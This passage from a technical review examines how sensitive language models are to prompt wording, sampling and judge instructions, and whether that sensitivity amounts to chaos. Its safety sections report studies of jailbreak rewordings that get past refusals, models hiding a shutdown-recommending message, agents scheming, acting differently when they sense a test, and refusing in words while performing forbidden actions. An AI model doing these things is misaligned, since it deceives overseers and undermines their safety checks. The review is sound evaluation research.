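where the sum runs over all possible answers k. If one prompt gives "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40%, and another gives each 50% of the time, the distance is 0.1. This means that no outcome, or group of outcomes, differs in probability by more than 10 percentage points. It also means that no way of sharing random draws could make the answers differ less than 10% of the time, whereas independent draws would differ half the time.

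At temperature zero, all the probability is on one token, so this distance between next-token distributions is 1 if the top token changes (a flip) and 0 if it doesn't. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) shows that the ratio of the flip rate to the average distance approaches one as the temperature falls.

Distances estimated from samples tend to be too high, because even two batches from the same prompt rarely match exactly. In *Forking Fast*, outcome distributions estimated from separate runs with 200 continuations were typically about 0.045 apart. The error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so with 30 continuations it would be about 0.12, more than the true distance in the "yes" and "no" example. Testers can measure this error by comparing two batches from the same prompt. They also need to compare answers or labels instead of whole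 texts. Almost every long sampled text is unique, so the estimated distance between two batches of texts would be close to 1 even if the prompts were identical.

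## How much answers change with wording and format

People word and format the same question in different ways, and they make typos. To measure how much this changes a model's answers, researchers give it the same test questions in several wordings or formats and compare the results.

### Four measures of prompt sensitivity

The accuracy spread is the gap between a model's highest and lowest accuracy across a set of formats. It depends partly on how many formats the tester tries. If accuracy varies across formats along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the expected spread is about 6.5 points with 12 formats and 10 points with 100. The standard deviation doesn't grow like this as the tester adds formats.

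The flip rate counts changes question by question. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) uses a version called PromptSensiScore, which is the share of prompt pairs in which one answer is right and the other wrong, averaged over all questions. A switch from one wrong answer to another doesn't count. With 12 prompts, a question the model gets right under 6 of them scores 36/66, or 0.55, and a question it gets right under 11 scores 11/66, or 0.17.

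Rank correlation shows whether the choice of format affects which model looks best. For K models, Spearman's version is

ρ = 1 − 6·Σd²/(K(K² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's ranks under two formats. The value is 1 if the order stays the same and −1 if it reverses. With four models, swapping the top two gives 0.8.

The fourth measure uses probabilities and doesn't require a correct answer. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, give a model N versions of a prompt and record its response y(j) to each version x(j). They then calculate how much the probability of each response changes when another version replaces the prompt that produced it:

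ψ = 1/(N(N − 1)) · ΣΣ (1/L(j))·|ln(P(y(j)|x(i)) / P(y(j)|x(j)))|

L(j) is the number of tokens in response j, and the sums run over all i and j. The index is the average of ψ over a whole test. If a one-token answer has a probability of 90% after one version and 60% after another, the difference contributes ln 1.5, or about 0.41, even though the model probably gives that answer both times.

The index can also rise because of differences in a response's wording that don't change the answer. If one version of a prompt leads to "B" and another to "The answer is B", each response may be very unlikely after the other prompt, although both choose the same option. This may help explain why changing the template had a larger effect than paraphrasing for Llama-2-7B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Changing the template gave an index of 1.12, which corresponds to a typical threefold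 change in probability per token, while paraphrasing gave 0.16, or about 17%. On open-ended instructions, paraphrasing had the largest effect in six of the eight models.

### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) introduced the accuracy spread in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, which compared average scores across a wide range of prompt templates. The largest effect is still widely quoted. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (Janeiro, Videau and colleagues, 2026) reports that superficial formatting choices changed scores by up to 76 points. That is an extreme case because it compares the best format with the worst, so it reveals little about the typical effect.

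In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argued that much of the reported sensitivity comes from how researchers score answers. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates that differed in instructions, option labels and requested answer format.

The conventional way to score a multiple-choice test is to compare the probabilities the model gives to the listed options and take the highest as its answer, without letting the model write a reply. If the model would almost always begin its reply with "The", the options share only a tiny remainder of the probability, and the most probable option may not be the one the model would have named in its reply.

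Hua and colleagues compared this method with letting the model write its answer and having a second model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judge whether it matched the correct one. On ARC-Challenge, a test of school science, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% under conventional scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. It also fell for an older model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, from 14.1 points to 1.8, so the improvement doesn't depend on recent models being more robust.

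| Test | Rank correlation, conventional scoring | Rank correlation, model as judge | Questions with the same correctness under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
| SimpleQA | none available | 0.81 | 88% |

The correlations for the first four tests cover four models each, and those for the last two cover all seven. The last column comes from a separate check by human annotators.

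The MATH row shows that a judge isn't always necessary. Its conventional scoring used software that recognizes equivalent mathematical expressions, and it ranked the models as consistently as the judge did.

On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the judge raised the correlation only to 0.50. Adding the other three models raised it to 0.90, probably because they were easy to tell apart from the first four. The choice of template can therefore still affect the ranking of models with similar ability. *Brittlebench* (Janeiro et al., 2026) also found that meaning-preserving changes to prompts lowered the scores of leading models by up to 12% and altered the ranking in most comparisons.

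### Stable averages and unstable questions

For each test, Hua and colleagues also had three people mark one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. Correctness stayed the same under every template for 73% of the questions, which the researchers took as evidence that templates matter little. But it changed between templates for the other 27%, and for almost half the questions on GPQA Diamond. Rounding may account for some of the changes, since server load alone changed 2.5% of final answers in the test by Xin and colleagues.

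A very stable average is compatible with many unstable questions. Suppose a test has n questions and a share u of them are unstable. If the model gets each unstable question right with probability p under a randomly chosen template, independently of the others, the standard deviation of its accuracy across templates is

√(u·p(1 − p)/n)

For Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, u was 14%. With p = 0.5 and 1,000 questions, the formula gives 0.6 points, close to the half a point that Hua and colleagues measured. A longer test makes the average steadier but doesn't make any single answer more reliable. With 10,000 questions, the formula would give 0.2 points, and 14% of the questions would still be unstable.

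The calculation assumes that the flips are independent. A template that made many questions harder at once would move the average much more, so the small standard deviations suggest that few of the 12 templates had this effect.

A test can also measure consistency directly by counting a question as solved only if the model answers it correctly every time. This score is lower than ordinary accuracy even when no question is especially fragile. For example, a model with an independent 3% chance of failing on each attempt would answer correctly five times in a row only 86% of the time.

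### Rewording an agent's task

An AI agent carries out a task over many steps, for example by searching the web or changing a booking. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models on 165 general-assistant tasks from a benchmark called GAIA and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task and defined prompt robustness as

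R = min(accuracy on paraphrased tasks / accuracy on original tasks, 1)

Prompt robustness varied substantially between models, and the newest ones generally showed modest improvements. Most models handled tool failures and changes in data format well. Rabanser and colleagues found it counterintuitive that agents could handle real technical faults but still be vulnerable to a rephrased instruction.

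Because R compares two averages, it can miss changes that matter to an individual user. For example, an agent that solves only the first five of ten tasks in their original wording, and only the other five after paraphrasing, has an R of 1. R is also capped at 1, so an improvement gets the same score as no change.

Some tasks' outcomes change between runs even when the prompt isn't paraphrased. Rabanser and colleagues ran each original task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it, and averaged (2p − 1)² across tasks, where p is the share of runs that succeeded. This value is 1 for a task that always succeeds or always fails, and 0.36 for one that succeeds four times out of five. The average was low for all the models. A task-by-task measure of prompt sensitivity for agents would therefore have to subtract a lot of ordinary variation between runs.

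### Rewording the judge's instructions

When a model is used as a judge, the wording of the judging prompt can also matter. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on the original version and four paraphrases of each judging prompt. Annotators rated how similar the evaluations requested by the different versions were, giving an average of 76 out of 100, so a little of the variation in judgments may reflect real differences in meaning.

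Fleiss' kappa measures agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Repeating an identical prompt gave a kappa of 0.89. Across paraphrases, the average was 0.40 in the paper's detailed results but 0.24 in its text. Ten human annotators who worked from the same paraphrased instructions reached 0.80. Fleiss' kappa treats ratings of 4 and 5 as disagreeing just as much as ratings of 1 and 5, so the low figures don't necessarily mean that the judges' ratings were far apart.

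The averages again looked much steadier than the individual judgments. Switching from the default wording to the best one changed the correlation between the judge's scores and human scores by at most 0.02. But rewording sometimes changed which model ranked higher. When the judges assessed factual correctness on SQuAD, a reading test, models changed places in 43% of comparisons between prompts, while on one dialogue test the ranking never changed.

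This limits the conclusion of Hua and colleagues but doesn't overturn it. Their judge had the easier task of deciding whether an answer matched a reference. It agreed closely with the human annotators, and a second judge model gave similar results. The most similar task that Subasic and colleagues tested was rating correctness against a reference from 1 to 5, where kappa ranged from 0.20 to 0.85 depending on the judge model. A model's verdicts can replace human ones only after testers have checked that particular judge and prompt.

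### Rewording the answer options

The wording of the answer options also matters when the software scores them by probability. Janeiro and colleagues trained English and Spanish models on the same 120 billion tokens of text, machine-translated for the Spanish models. If the translation preserved the content, both models could have learned the same facts. Yet at 1 billion parameters, the English model scored 2.7 points higher on MMLU.

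They also trained an English model on text they had translated into Spanish and back, which changed the wording but not the language. It scored 2.3 points lower on ARC-Easy than the model trained on the original English, so familiarity with particular phrases was enough to produce a gap.

Their remedy, ParaEval, scores up to six wordings of every option and keeps the highest score for each:

answer = the option i with the largest value of max over j of ln P(a(i,j)|q)

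Here q is the question and a(i,j) is the jth wording of option i. The gap fell to 0.5 points on MMLU and to 0.1 in the English-only comparison. Applying the method only to the correct option raised the English model's accuracy on ARC-Easy by about 8 points, while applying it only to the wrong options lowered accuracy by about 12. Taking the best-scoring wording guarantees the direction of these changes, but their size shows how much the conventional score depends on phrasing.

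ParaEval is designed to test whether a model can show knowledge of a fact in at least one wording. A safety claim, however, usually requires acceptable behaviour, such as refusing a dangerous request, in every wording that a user is likely to choose. A method that scores each answer by its most favourable wording would hide the failures that matter for such a claim.

### Why equivalent prompts give different probabilities

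Liu and Chu explain prompt sensitivity with a first-order approximation. Let h be the vector that represents the prompt at some layer, Δh the difference between the vectors for two wordings, and π(y) the probability of the next token y. For a small difference,

Δ ln π(y) ≈ ∇ln π(y) · Δh

The gradient ∇ln π(y) says how quickly the log-probability changes with each number in h. The product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths, so

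|Δ ln π(y)| ≲ |∇ln π(y)|·|Δh|

If the gradient has length 0.1 and the difference has length 20, the log-probability can change by at most about 2, which is a factor of 7.4 in probability.

The researchers measured both lengths in 11 models with up to 4 billion parameters. In Llama 3.2 3B, the difference between equivalent prompts grew from almost zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank, but the bound still rose through the network. The researchers contrasted this with an image classifier, which drew images of the same class closer together in most of its layers. They concluded that language models are sensitive because the models push equivalent prompts apart.

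The bound is weaker evidence than it looks. It omits the higher-order terms of the expansion, which may be large when the difference has a length of 70, so it isn't a proven limit, as a Lipschitz bound would be. The actual change can also be far below the bound. In a space of 3,000 dimensions, a typical random difference would produce only about 2% of the maximum change.

The comparison with the image classifier also has a problem. Liu and Chu rescaled the image vectors to length 1, so the distance between any two couldn't exceed 2. They can't have done the same to the language model's vectors, because the distances between those reached 70. If the language model's vectors grow longer from layer to layer, the distance between two prompts can increase even while their directions become more alike.

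A causal test replaced the vector for one wording with the vector for the other partway through the network. In Qwen1.5-4B, doing this a quarter of the way through reduced the average gap in log-probability from 2.49 to 1.66. Doing it three quarters of the way through reduced the gap to 0.73, so probabilities that had differed by a factor of about 12 differed by a factor of about 2. Under almost any theory, making two computations more alike partway through would bring their outputs closer, so the test doesn't single out this one.

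The comparison of different edits is more useful in practice. Typing errors usually moved the vectors furthest, followed by changes to spacing, capitals and punctuation, and then by paraphrases. Typing errors break words into unfamiliar tokens, whereas the paraphrases replaced at most three words. Within each model family, a higher average bound was associated with a higher PromptSensiScore.

In all but two of the models, the template accounted for more of the variation in the logits than the question did. Only some templates ended with "Answer:", so the template partly determined whether the next token would be an option letter. This difficulty also affects conventional scoring.

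### Changes that leave the answer the same

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, looked for instability behind answers that stayed the same. They hid different combinations of words in a question and recorded v, the log-odds that the model gives to the correct answer. An interaction is the contribution that a group of words makes only when all of them are present. For the phrase "green hand", which means a beginner, it is

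I(green, hand) = v(green, hand) − v(green) − v(hand) + v(neither)

If these four values are 2.0, 0.3, 0.2 and 0, the interaction is 1.5. Larger groups follow the same pattern of alternating signs, and all the interactions add up to the model's actual output.

The researchers compared interactions under templates that differed only in minor formatting, such as capitals and separators. When the answer changed, about half of the important interactions reversed sign, and only 3% to 7% stayed similar. Even when the answer didn't change, most of them reversed sign or changed in size by more than a factor of two.

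They summarized this with an index that averages the relative difference between an interaction's values a and b under two templates:

|a − b| / ((|a| + |b|)/2)

The index runs from 0 to 2. Across 50 open models, it ranged from 1.27 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.75 for Mistral-7B-v0.3. If two values have the same sign, an index of 1.27 means one is about 4.5 times the other.

Interactions among many words were the least stable, perhaps partly because measurement errors accumulate. An interaction among ten words combines 1,024 measurements. If each has an independent random error, the error in the total is 32 times as large as in a single measurement. Hiding words also makes the inputs unlike ordinary text. The index falls as models give more consistent answers, so it is related to visible behaviour, but an unstable interaction isn't in itself a failure that a user would notice.

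### What reduces prompt sensitivity

Qin and colleagues found four factors that go with lower sensitivity:

- Fine-tuning a model to follow instructions
- More parameters
- A dense network, which uses all its parameters for every token
- Worked examples in the prompt, with most of the benefit usually coming from the first

The alternative to a dense network is a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks. A small change to the prompt may alter the router's choice, which would add another threshold to the computation.

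Chatterjee and colleagues agree with Qin and colleagues that worked examples reduce prompt sensitivity, but found that larger size and instruction tuning don't necessarily do so. With changed templates on MMLU, instruction tuning lowered their sensitivity index from 1.12 to 0.81 for Llama-2-7B but raised it from 1.22 to 1.46 for Mistral-7B. Their index tracks the exact text of a response, whereas Qin and colleagues track the correct answer, so the studies may be measuring different things. Of the factors studied, worked examples have the strongest evidence of reducing sensitivity.

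Developers can also train models on varied formats. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, rewrote test questions in multiple-choice, true-or-false, fill-in-the-blank and open-ended formats. Before training, GLM4-9B answered 12.1% of the questions correctly in all four formats. Training on all four raised this to 19.6%, while additional multiple-choice training left it at 12.1%.

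These low figures partly reflect difficulty, because a model can guess a true-or-false answer but not an open-ended one. The untrained model solved only 24.8% of the fill-in-the-blank versions, so the share it solved in all four formats could not have been higher than that. That share was 49% of its maximum before training and 60% of the new, higher maximum afterwards, so the model became more consistent as well as more accurate.

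### What this means for the claim of chaos

Sensitivity that developers can predict and reduce could still be chaotic. A chaotic system can have predictable averages, and changing one constant from 4 to 3.3 removes chaos from the logistic map. But these experiments provide little evidence for chaos. Many compare short answers or the probability of a single next token, which leaves almost no steps over which a small difference could grow.

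Thresholds could explain many of the results more simply. A worked example shows the model what form the answer should take. If this widens the logit margin, each edit is less likely to reverse the choice. None of these studies measured the margin before and after adding examples, so this explanation needs a direct test.

The result that looks most like chaos comes from Subasic and colleagues, who found that prompts for a judge model with more similar meanings didn't produce more similar judgments (correlation −0.11, not statistically significant). However, nearly all the prompt similarity scores lay between 0.92 and 0.95, a range too narrow to reveal much. The scores also came from a separate model, so they may not reflect how far apart the prompts were in the judge's internal representations.

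The clearest test for chaos is to keep shrinking the perturbation and check whether answers flip less often or only flip later. Rewording can't provide this test because the smallest possible edit to a prompt is one token.

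## How much refusals and other safety behaviour change

Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests, so refusals might be more stable than ordinary answers. Researchers have tested this by repeating harmful requests, rewording them, and changing details of scenarios in which a model could break rules or deceive people.

### Repeating the same request

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful requests. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1. A second model then labelled each response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. The label changed at least once for 18% to 28% of requests, depending on the model, with an average of 24.9%. That average fell to 17.8% when partial help was counted as compliance and to 11.4% when it was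 counted as refusal.

Flip rates like these depend on the number of runs. If every request had an independent 1% chance of an unusual label on each run, about 18% of requests would show at least one in 20 runs. But the compliance that Larsen found was concentrated in a small share of requests. The model fully complied at least once in 454 of the 3,504 combinations of model and request (13%), and in the median one of those 454, it complied about half the time.

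Requests for copyrighted text were the least stable. For 89% of them, fewer than 16 of the 20 labels agreed, compared with 22% of hacking requests and none of the 15 requests about self-harm.

Larsen also checked how well a single run represents the rest. For Llama 3.1 8B, one run matched the majority of five runs 98.7% of the time at temperature zero and 90.3% at temperature 1. Across all 20 runs, agreement was 92.5%. But the majority is a lenient standard for safety, because a model that complies in two runs out of five still counts as refusing.

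Average refusal rates change much less than individual refusals. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Brittle is Agent Safety?*, gave 375 harmful tasks to eight models acting as agents with simulated tools. They tested each model in two set-ups, using both greedy decoding and temperature 0.6 in each. In 13 of the 16 comparisons, the refusal rate changed by less than 2 percentage points, although Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose by 9 points in one set-up. Ma and colleagues concluded that an agent's safety response is highly deterministic. But as with accuracy, the average can stay steady while individual responses change in ways that cancel out.

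*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) compared repeated runs under greedy decoding. Only 12% to 58% of responses were identical from one run to the next. The refusal verdict changed in 1.0% to 4.3% of cases, but about as many responses switched to refusal as switched away from it, so the overall refusal rate barely changed.

Some safety failures have little to do with harmful content. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, ran about 90 prompts up to 100 times each on four models. GPT-OSS-20B failed in 7.8% of runs at temperature zero, but most of these failures were gibberish, and only 1.3% of runs produced harmful content. The other three models' average failure rates stayed fairly steady across temperatures. All four models had fewer failure-free prompts after many runs than after three, as expected when each prompt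 has more chances to fail.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) likewise reports that harmful requests succeed much more often when testers repeat each one 100 times and count it as a success if any attempt works. The success rates also depended heavily on how the researchers scored the responses.

### How much of the change comes from the judge

Larsen could measure the judge's inconsistency because some models answered certain requests identically with all five seeds at temperature zero. Qwen 2.5 7B did so for 154 requests, and the judge gave mixed labels to the identical responses for 9 of them (5.8%). If the same rate applied to all 876 requests, the judge alone would account for more than half of this model's 9.2% flip rate at temperature zero. For Llama, the judge was inconsistent on only 1 of 643 such requests, so the judge's contribution varies greatly between models.

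The wording of the judge's instructions also affects the results, as Subasic and colleagues found for other kinds of rating. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) collected one response from each of six models to each of 400 harmful requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged the responses under 12 versions of the instructions, all with the same definition of harm. DeepSeek V3's measured rate of harmful responses ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% for the same set of responses, while GPT-4.1's varied by only 2.1 percentage points.

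Copyright was again the outlier, with the measured rate of harmful responses changing by 39.6 points, compared with at most 5.4 in any other category. Some of the instability that Larsen found in copyright requests may therefore come from disagreement about what counts as harmful, particularly since both studies drew requests from the HarmBench benchmark.

### Rewording a refused request

In *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, Heverin (2026) tried 25 variants of each of about 65 requests that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had refused. GPT-4o refused 95.6% of the variants and GPT-4.1 refused 94.7%. But for 28% of the original requests with GPT-4o and 32% with GPT-4.1, at least one variant got full or partial help.

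These failures were also concentrated in a minority of requests. Most requests had no successful variant, whereas about 67% of those to GPT-4o and 74% of those to GPT-4.1 would have had at least one if every variant had the same independent chance of success. The content of a request mattered more than its phrasing. Neither model ever helped with executable malware, but some kinds of harmful text had flip rates of 16% to 24%. Some variants also changed what was requested, so not every flip shows sensitivity to wording alone.

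Refusals in these studies were about as stable as correct answers. Under greedy decoding, 1.0% to 4.3% of refusal verdicts changed between runs, while server load changed 2.5% of final answers in Xin and colleagues' mathematics test. Rewording changed the outcome at least once for 28% to 32% of refused requests, and changing the template did so for 27% of the questions that Hua and colleagues checked by hand. The comparison is rough because the models and the number of variants differed.

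### Rule-breaking and deception in test scenarios

Some evaluations measure a model's propensity, which is how often it does something undesirable when it has the opportunity. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports the largest test of how a scenario's details affect propensity. The researchers placed 23 models in 11 scenarios where the model could act against its operators' wishes, for example by hiding a message that recommended shutting it down. They varied 12 factors independently and collected 628,653 samples.

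To estimate each factor's effect, they fitted a logistic regression:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂

Here p is the probability of the unwanted action, b is a baseline, and each c depends on the setting of one factor. Changing a factor's setting multiplies the odds, p/(1 − p), by a fixed number called the odds ratio. An odds ratio of 1.5 raises p from 10% to 14%, or from 50% to 60%.

AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* found that giving the model a goal multiplied the odds of unwanted behaviour by roughly 1.5, and putting that goal in conflict with what the humans wanted had about the same effect. When either factor clearly affected a particular model in a particular scenario, it increased the unwanted behaviour 92% of the time.

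Irrelevant details had less effect. Changing the date of the scenario or the name of the tag around the model's reasoning made very little difference on average. Some combinations of model and scenario showed clear effects, but in no consistent direction. Each factor had eight settings, giving 28 pairs to compare, so some apparent effects would occur by chance. Adding irrelevant material increased unwanted behaviour in Anthropic's models, decreased it in Meta's and hardly affected Google's.

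AISI also reports that "non-strategic" factors explained about half of the changes in behaviour. These factors include explicit instructions to avoid misbehaviour or to consult humans, which had some of the largest effects in the study, so not all of that half came from irrelevant details.

Other studies found much larger shifts. In *SchemeArena*, Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested agents in 400 scenarios for scheming, which means secretly pursuing a goal that conflicts with the assigned task. Without added pressure or goals, the agents schemed in 22–32% of scenarios. Adding a long-term goal raised this to 74–81%, an odds ratio of at least 6. Telling the agents that failure would have bad consequences added only 2 to 8.5 percentage points.

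The shift is more informative than the rates themselves, for two reasons. Ruan and colleagues kept only scenarios in which at least one model had already schemed. They also report that their automated monitor had 83.03% accuracy, 83.03% precision and 100% recall against human labels, which is possible only if it labelled every case in that sample as scheming. The check therefore doesn't show that the monitor can recognize innocent behaviour.

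System prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, can have a similarly large effect. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, compared a neutral system prompt with one that stressed caution and one that encouraged tool use. The share of runs without a forbidden action varied across the prompts by 21 percentage points in the least affected model and 57 in the most affected. The three prompts asked for different things, so this is evidence that models respond to instructions, not that they respond to meaningless changes in wording. The models sometimes refused in words while carrying out the forbidden action, so a test that checks only the text would miss some failures.

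### Consistent and inconsistent errors

A model that makes the same mistake every time presents a different problem from one that makes a different mistake on each run. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, separates the two by splitting a model's error into parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average behaviour is from the correct result, and variance measures how much individual runs differ from that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the total error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake on every run and 1 if its runs vary but are correct on average.

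In their coding experiments, each run either passes or fails a software test. If a model passes a test with probability p, the average squared error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). The error-incoherence for that test is therefore p. A test that the model passes 90% of the time has an error of 0.1, of which 0.01 is squared bias and 0.09 is variance.

Hägele and colleagues sampled at least 30 answers to most questions from models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini. Errors were more incoherent on questions where the models reasoned for longer. Harder questions tend to need more reasoning, so the researchers also split the answers to each question into a longer and a shorter half. The longer answers were considerably more incoherent but similarly accurate.

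This doesn't establish that longer reasoning causes inconsistency. Giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. A run may instead become long because the model has taken an unproductive approach. Larger models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions, but equally or less consistent on the hardest.

Averaging several answers reduces variance but not bias. This held for o4-mini on difficult science questions, where variance fell in proportion to 1/E when E answers were averaged. An agent often can't average over several attempts, because it can't undo a real-world action and try again.

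Hägele and colleagues infer that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will tend to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their evidence comes mostly from tasks with a known correct answer. For open-ended safety questions, they could measure only how much the answers varied, and some of that variation may be in wording. They also caution that bias could dominate where training rewards the wrong thing.

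A failure with high variance can still be deliberate. If a model sabotaged a task on purpose in one run out of ten and performed it correctly in the other nine, the calculation above would give an error-incoherence of 90%.

### Scatter, cues and triggers

Different patterns of behaviour can produce the same failure rate. The table gives three hypothetical ways for a model to fail in 1% of runs. For each, it gives the share of prompts that would produce both successes and failures if testers ran every prompt 20 times.

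| Pattern | How the 1% arises | Prompts with mixed results |
|---|---|---|
| Scatter near a decision boundary | 2% of prompts fail half the time | 2% |
| Steady shift from a meaningful cue | Half the prompts contain the cue and fail 1.8% of the time; the rest fail 0.2% of the time | About 17% |
| Rare specific trigger | 1% of prompts contain the trigger and always fail | 0% |

Results vary even when testers repeat a prompt unchanged, and irrelevant edits move them in both directions. Most of the refusal results fit this pattern, including the findings that flips are concentrated in borderline requests and nearly cancel out between runs. Larsen also found that requests with more compliance had less stable labels, but this is weak evidence for a boundary. The models usually refuse, so a request with 30% compliance can't have a stable label. Measuring the probability of refusal before and after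 an edit would be a better test.

A cue moves behaviour in the same direction across many prompts, so its effect remains after averaging over them. Testers detect the effect by adding or removing the cue while keeping everything else the same, as Järviniemi and colleagues did with goal conflict.

Signs that a model is being tested are a particularly important cue, because a model that behaves better under test will look safer than it is. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) took reasoning in which a model had remarked that it was being tested, and compared how the model continued from that point with the remark kept and with it cut. Keeping a remark about a safety test raised the refusal rate by 3.9 percentage points. For remarks about a capabilities test, the difference was 0.8 points, which could be chance. The models often made a similar remark again after the cut, so the comparison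 may understate the effect.

Triggers are the hardest of the three to find. Repeating a prompt that lacks the trigger won't reveal it, and rewording a prompt that contains the trigger may remove it. The closest evidence concerns a tag, used in many published alignment tests, that instructs the model to reason in a scratchpad. Some researchers suspect that models have learned to behave differently when a prompt includes this tag. Järviniemi and colleagues found a small effect of this kind in the most capable group of models, but they could detect it only because they had chosen in advance to test that tag.

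## Does the sensitivity meet the definition of chaos?

Chaos is defined for a particular system and rule, so the answer depends on how the model runs. Greedy decoding is the natural case to test because it has no random draws. Jones built a loop that feeds back an average of token embeddings instead of one chosen token. This loop is a useful comparison because it does become chaotic at some settings.

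Some definitions of chaos also require mixing. In a mixing system, trajectories that start close together eventually spread over the whole region of motion, just as milk stirred into coffee ends up evenly distributed wherever it was poured. After enough time, knowing where a trajectory started no longer helps predict where it will be.

| Criterion | Ordinary greedy generation | Jones's continuous loop |
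|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Yes, if the arithmetic is reproducible | Yes, under the same condition |
| Bounded | Yes for the internal vectors; no for the whole text, which keeps growing | Yes (proved) |
| Non-repeating | No in the strict sense; often yes over the length of a real answer | Yes in most chaotic cases, over 100,000 steps |
| Exponential growth of tiny differences | Undefined for tokens; no clear sign of it in the internal vectors before the first different token | Yes (measured) |
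| Mixing | Untested, and unlikely while the prompt stays in the context | Untested |

Sampled generation fails the first criterion, determinism, because sampling adds randomness from outside. An experimenter can restore determinism by using the same random draws in both runs and treating them as part of the rule.

Mixing is doubtful because it requires the effect of the starting point to fade, and a prompt that remains in the model's context can keep affecting the output. Even without a growing context, the starting point can matter indefinitely. At one setting, Jones's loop repeats either "The existence" or "is it", depending on where it starts.

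### A finite system has to repeat itself

Greedy decoding with a fixed-length context has a finite number of possible states. Jaca and colleagues used a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens and a context of 3,096 tokens, which allows about 10^16,042 different windows of text. If the next token depends only on the window, then once a window recurs, the model repeats everything that followed it the first time. The text must therefore either end or eventually start repeating. Stored results from earlier windows add more states, but still finitely many, because the computer stores numbers with limited precision.

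*Exact Lyapunov spectra of affine cellular automata and the parity rule on networks* (Rollier and Baetens, 2026) makes the same point about cellular automata, which are grids of cells that update by a fixed rule. A finite grid eventually repeats its states in a cycle, so it cannot be chaotic in the strict sense.

Taken alone, this argument would also rule out chaos in every computer simulation of the weather. A simpler example is the doubling map, which doubles a number between 0 and 1, drops the whole-number part, and is chaotic in exact arithmetic. Each step shifts the number's binary digits one place to the left and discards the first, so a computer that stores 53 digits reaches exactly zero after about 53 steps. The map is still considered chaotic because the computer only approximates it.

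Greedy generation is different because choosing a single token is part of the rule, so exact arithmetic would not remove that choice. Jones notes that as the temperature approaches zero, his loop approaches a rule with finitely many possible outputs, and every sequence under that rule eventually repeats.

Small models often repeat themselves long before the theoretical limit of 10^16,042 windows, which has no practical meaning. Farid had GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M continue 40 prompts for 320 tokens each under greedy decoding. Each model ended in an exact loop on 37 of the 40 prompts, and the typical loop was 22 or 23 tokens long. The loops also became more stable as they continued. In GPT-2, the median of the smallest logit margin in a cycle rose from 0.36 in the second cycle to 3.63 in the twentieth, so only an increasingly large disturbance could break the loop.

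Newer models can get stuck without repeating their text exactly. Farid gave Qwen3-0.6B, a small reasoning model, 18 school mathematics problems at a temperature of 0.2. It never fell into an exact loop, but on 13 of the problems it kept returning to the same step in slightly different words until it reached the 1,024-token limit. This output is non-repeating in the ordinary sense, but runs this short can't show what would happen later, and random sampling may have caused some of the variation.

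### Text has no infinitesimal changes

Altering the prompt's embeddings allows differences much smaller than one token, but the model still feeds back whole tokens.

Until two runs choose different tokens, their inputs differ only in the prompt. Over that stretch, a theorem about attention by Castin and colleagues limits how fast the difference between the runs can grow, although they don't draw this conclusion. If the vectors stay bounded, one layer of attention multiplies the difference by at most a constant times √n for n tokens. A dense model with 28 layers therefore multiplies it by at most a constant times n¹⁴.

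This limit is enormous, but it is polynomial, so exponential growth would eventually exceed it. Leaving out the constant, the highest possible average growth rate over n tokens is 14·ln(n)/n, which is about 0.097 per token at 1,000 tokens and 0.0002 at a million. The long-run Lyapunov exponent therefore can't be positive along an unchanged text. The theorem doesn't rule out rapid growth over a few hundred tokens, so we still need measurements at realistic lengths.

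Farid lists the Lyapunov exponent of token generation as unmeasured and an open problem, and suggests that existing algorithms could estimate it for models the size of GPT-2. Any estimate would have to specify what happens to the difference between two runs when a token changes.

### Damage spreading

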